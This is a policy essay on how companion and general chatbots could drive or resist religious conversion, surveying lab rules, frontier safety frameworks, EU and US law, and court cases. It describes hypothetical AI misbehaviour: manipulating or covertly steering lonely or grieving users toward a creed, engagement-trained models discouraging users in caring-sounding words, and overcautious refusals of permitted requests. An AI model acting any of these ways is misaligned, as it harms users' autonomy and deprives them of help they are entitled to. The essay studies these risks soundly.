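OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its "root" rules, which no business or user can switch off, forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user feels like giving up on his friends because they never understand him. The model should ask whether he has told them how he feels, rather than invite him to focus on "what you already have here with me". Models may be warm to a lonely user, but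 they must not start a flirtation or claim a special connection.

OpenAI now tests for emotional dependence before releasing a model, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed the company's rules on this rose from 50% to 97% after a 2025 update. That increase doesn't show that users went on to see more of their friends. No trial seems to have tested whether people call someone when a chatbot suggests it, or whether such suggestions make conversion less likely.

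Advising users to talk to someone they trust can also backfire. A young man whose only friends belong to a neo-Nazi group may call his recruiter. A wife whose husband controls whom she sees may have no outside contact except the chatbot. It would be better to suggest talking to someone who doesn't share the new belief or, if the user knows no one like that, to a helpline or professional.

### Comfort without a doctrine

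The matching safeguard for people in crisis is to refer them to other help and never offer a doctrine as the cure. OpenAI tells its models to acknowledge what users feel without endorsing unfounded beliefs that might distress them. The Decoder reports that after the same update, the share of compliant replies about psychosis rose from 27% to 92%.

No published test seems to cover doctrines offered as cures, though one would be inexpensive to run. Researchers could send many models a message like Nadia's about her mother's perfume, and have judges check whether each reply made relief from grief depend on a doctrine she had not mentioned.

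Banning chatbots from offering any religious comfort would go too far. A chatbot that answered a grieving Catholic's request for a prayer by sending her to a therapist would be pushing a psychiatric view of grief that she hadn't asked for. The rule should therefore depend on whether the user or the chatbot brings up the belief.

### Pauses before large steps

A chatbot could suggest that a user wait before doing something public or hard to undo. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should encourage rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one instead of searching for flights. But this advice responds to signs of mania, so a well-rested man who wants to resign and join a commune would not receive it.

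Older institutions impose pauses on healthy people. American consumers have three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. Catholic canon law requires anyone who wants to be a nun or monk to wait at least four years before taking permanent vows, one as a novice and three under temporary vows, evidently on the view that a sincere vocation can survive the delay.

Researchers don't know whether it would help for a chatbot to suggest that users wait before acting. A trial could randomly assign users who ask for help with a resignation letter or a public declaration of faith to get either the draft alone or the draft with a suggestion to wait a week before sending it. Researchers would then ask both groups about regret a year later. Users should be able to ignore the suggestion, because delay is sometimes dangerous, as it could be for a woman planning to leave an abusive sect that night.

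### A fresh reader

In the logs of 19 users with delusions, the chatbots' earlier messages strongly predicted their later ones. A second copy of the model that took no part in the conversation might therefore assess the user's ideas more soberly. It could read the user's theory without the earlier chats, or review the past month's chats and flag that the first copy had agreed with nearly everything.

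The conspiracy experiments indirectly support using a fresh review. A corrective conversation with a second chatbot reversed people's new beliefs, but it took place only minutes after those beliefs had formed. Nobody appears to have tried a fresh review on someone who has spent months building a belief. A second copy of the same model would also share any slant from training, so a different company's model might be a better reviewer.

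### What the laboratories' rules cover

OpenAI's most specific rule on persuasion forbids its models to help manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. The rule is root-level, which means developers and users can't override it. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it may give him general arguments but not ones tailored to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

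The rule doesn't mention religion. A letter that exploits the same neighbour's insecurities to draw him into a church would fall only under OpenAI's broader commitments against manipulation, which include no religious examples.

OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users towards the models' own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints. This would rule out a model that slowly promoted a creed nobody had asked for. But OpenAI generally lets businesses that build on its models choose a viewpoint. In one example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A church could presumably build a Catholic companion in the same way. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it doesn't want outside customisation to undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. It also admits that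 its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and to be even-handed by default on contested questions. Claude may give emotional support but should also help people find support elsewhere. These principles are less tied to politics than a rule about voters, so they apply better to conversion, but they leave more to the model's judgement.

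None of these rules would stop a slow conversion in which the user asks the questions and the model answers honestly. Nor should they.

### Thresholds for severe harm

The companies also have frameworks for catastrophic risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes what Google calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect extra harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

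Google counts changes that happen "over the course of interactions", so slow change can qualify. But two features of the threshold make it a poor fit for conversion. Google classes manipulation as a form of misuse, so the threshold seems to miss an AI companion that drew people into a creed without anyone intending it. The total harm must also be severe, so a thousand people joining a lawful sect and losing touch with their families would probably not count. In the April 2026 version, Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, though only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment.

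OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the tracked risks, leaving it to be addressed through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

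In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research under OpenAI's framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was milder, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Conversion seems to fail the last criterion, because it is rarely instantaneous and people can leave a religion, as many who joined the Unification Church did within two years. But some of its consequences are irremediable. A woman who leaves a sect at fifty can't get back her thirties or have the children she decided not to have. Even so, a framework for catastrophes may be the wrong place for this risk, provided that other rules cover it.

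Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties and lists manipulation among four systemic risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI has capability levels for the other three risks but none for manipulation, which it thinks companies may handle best by monitoring models after release. Because this monitoring is aimed at campaigns, it could miss the manipulation of a lonely user who talks to one AI companion every night.

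### The law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to harmful effect. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

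A slow conversion could still fall under the ban, because the Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. Consent matters more than speed, since there is no manipulative technique to ban if a user knows what the chatbot is promoting and gets honest answers. If the owner hid the purpose, a regulator would still have to show significant harm. Lost savings or a breakdown might qualify, but a new faith alone surely would not. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas they also count damage to a person's reasoning as a harm in itself. On their view, the hidden purpose would wrong even a user who ended up happy in her new church. She would probably have no case under Article 5, which also doesn't list grief as a vulnerability.

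The EU also has a code of practice for the most advanced models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk when it targets large populations or powerful decision-makers, so an ordinary user's conversion would be too small to count.

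New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York requires operators to tell users, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both states require operators to have a protocol for suicidal users. These laws address suicide risk and deception about what the chatbot is. An adult who knows she is talking to software and isn't suicidal could convert without the operator breaking either law.

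In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company might well be deceiving its customers if it sold a companion as neutral while secretly using it to recruit for a sect, or if its chatbot claimed to be a real priest. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because it requires a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, and a user can usually close the app.

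American courts would also refuse to rule on whether a creed is true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against leaders of a movement who claimed to heal the sick, the Supreme Court held that a jury could not decide whether religious teachings were true. Regulators could therefore act against concealed ownership or a false claim to be a priest, but not against a doctrine because it is strange.

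Dukić and colleagues found that Britain's online safety rules often did not cover standalone chatbots. They want stronger duties for any system that relies on memory and emotional rapport, whether or not its maker calls it a companion.

### Freedom to change one's mind

Safeguards against conversion can easily end up protecting whatever people already believe. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to change one's religion, and judges have had to decide how far others may go in trying to persuade someone to do so. Greece convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he called on the wife of an Orthodox cantor and talked to her about his faith. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of religion. It distinguished ordinary sharing of one's faith from improper pressure on people in distress or need.

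Five years later, the same court considered three Pentecostal air force officers whom Greece had convicted of the same offence. It accepted the convictions for approaching airmen under their command, who might have found it hard to end the conversation, but not for approaching civilians. The court focused on the relationship between speaker and listener, which seems the right focus for chatbots too. Although no rank or law binds her, a user who depends on a companion chatbot for comfort every night is in a weaker position than one who asks a general assistant about Islam and can walk away, as the civilians could.

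Many people also want to change their beliefs. A student who has lost her childhood faith may ask for the best case for Buddhism, and a lifelong conservative may want help to understand socialism from the inside. OpenAI lets its models argue for a view on request, and a user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind should get arguments. A chatbot that answered every such request with warnings would be treating curiosity as a sign that something is wrong with the user.

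Monitoring chats for harmful conversions produces many false alarms and intrudes on users' privacy. Suppose a company scans the chats of a million users, 100 of whom are undergoing such a conversion. If the scan catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 true cases and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be true cases, and staff would have read thousands of private conversations about God and marriage to find them. These numbers are invented, but scanning for any rare outcome has the same problem. In a country that punishes people for leaving Islam, a file marking a user as a likely convert could get her killed. A fresh review that the user requests and only the user sees avoids most of these problems, though it will miss people who never ask for one.

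Some conversions are plainly good. A man who leaves a neo-Nazi movement may change his beliefs, friends and life story all at once, and show every marker of conversion. Helping him may require things a recruiter also provides, such as patience and company after he loses his old friends. OpenAI wants its models to discourage violent extremism in users who seem vulnerable to it, rather than stay neutral, but without lecturing them. Dukić and colleagues recommend that models do more than refuse, with ways to calm a conversation and refer the user to help before violence is imminent.

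No safeguard can be neutral about every worldview. Drawing the line at violence is defensible because people of most faiths and parties can accept that limit. For nonviolent views, rules about how a chatbot may persuade are safer than rules about which beliefs it may lead users to. A chatbot should not hide its purpose or cut a user off from critics, even to get the user out of a group its makers dislike.

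### A man who wants to join

Suppose Owen, a 31-year-old nurse, asks a general-purpose chatbot to help him join a religious community on a farm. The community's sixty members pool their wages, own no smartphones and see relatives twice a year. It is lawful, and Owen has visited three times. He makes five requests over a few weeks.

| Owen asks for | Respectful help | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| A letter of application | Put his own reasons into clear words | Weaken the letter, or add a conviction he has not expressed |
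| An idea of what life there is like | Describe the rules and suggest talking to current and former members | Talk only about notorious cults, or only about peace and belonging |
| A message to his sister | Help him explain his decision, and ask whether she might like to visit | Advise him to tell her once it is too late to object |
| A resignation letter | Write it, and mention once that unpaid leave would let him try the life first | Refuse, or repeat the worry every time he writes |
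| A document giving the community his flat | Explain that he may not get it back and suggest his own lawyer | Tell him he has been brainwashed, or draft it without comment |

An AI system can interfere with Owen's decision in either direction. Advising him to keep things from his sister would help the community, while refusing to write the resignation letter would help whoever wants him to stay. A respectful system would write his letters and also tell him what he would need to know to change his mind.

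The suggestion about unpaid leave is the hardest to judge. A friend would probably make it, but would be a nuisance if they repeated it every day. Making it once seems right, because Owen could find the job again. The flat is worth raising more often, because he might need somewhere to live if he left the farm.

Some facts would justify doing less of what Owen asks. He might be sixteen, or not have slept for days. He might mention that the community won't let him see a lawyer, or that he is afraid of what will happen if he refuses. The chatbot should then put his safety first and encourage him to speak to someone outside the group. The community's strictness would not justify doing less, since people have chosen poverty and obedience for centuries and many have been glad of it.

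The company that runs the chatbot also has an interest in Owen's decision, because it would lose him as a customer if he gave up his smartphone. Training that rewarded long use could produce a model that discouraged him for reasons unrelated to his welfare, in words that sounded like concern. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the company does not intend to optimise its models for revenue, or for time spent on them that doesn't benefit the user, but Owen has no way to check this.
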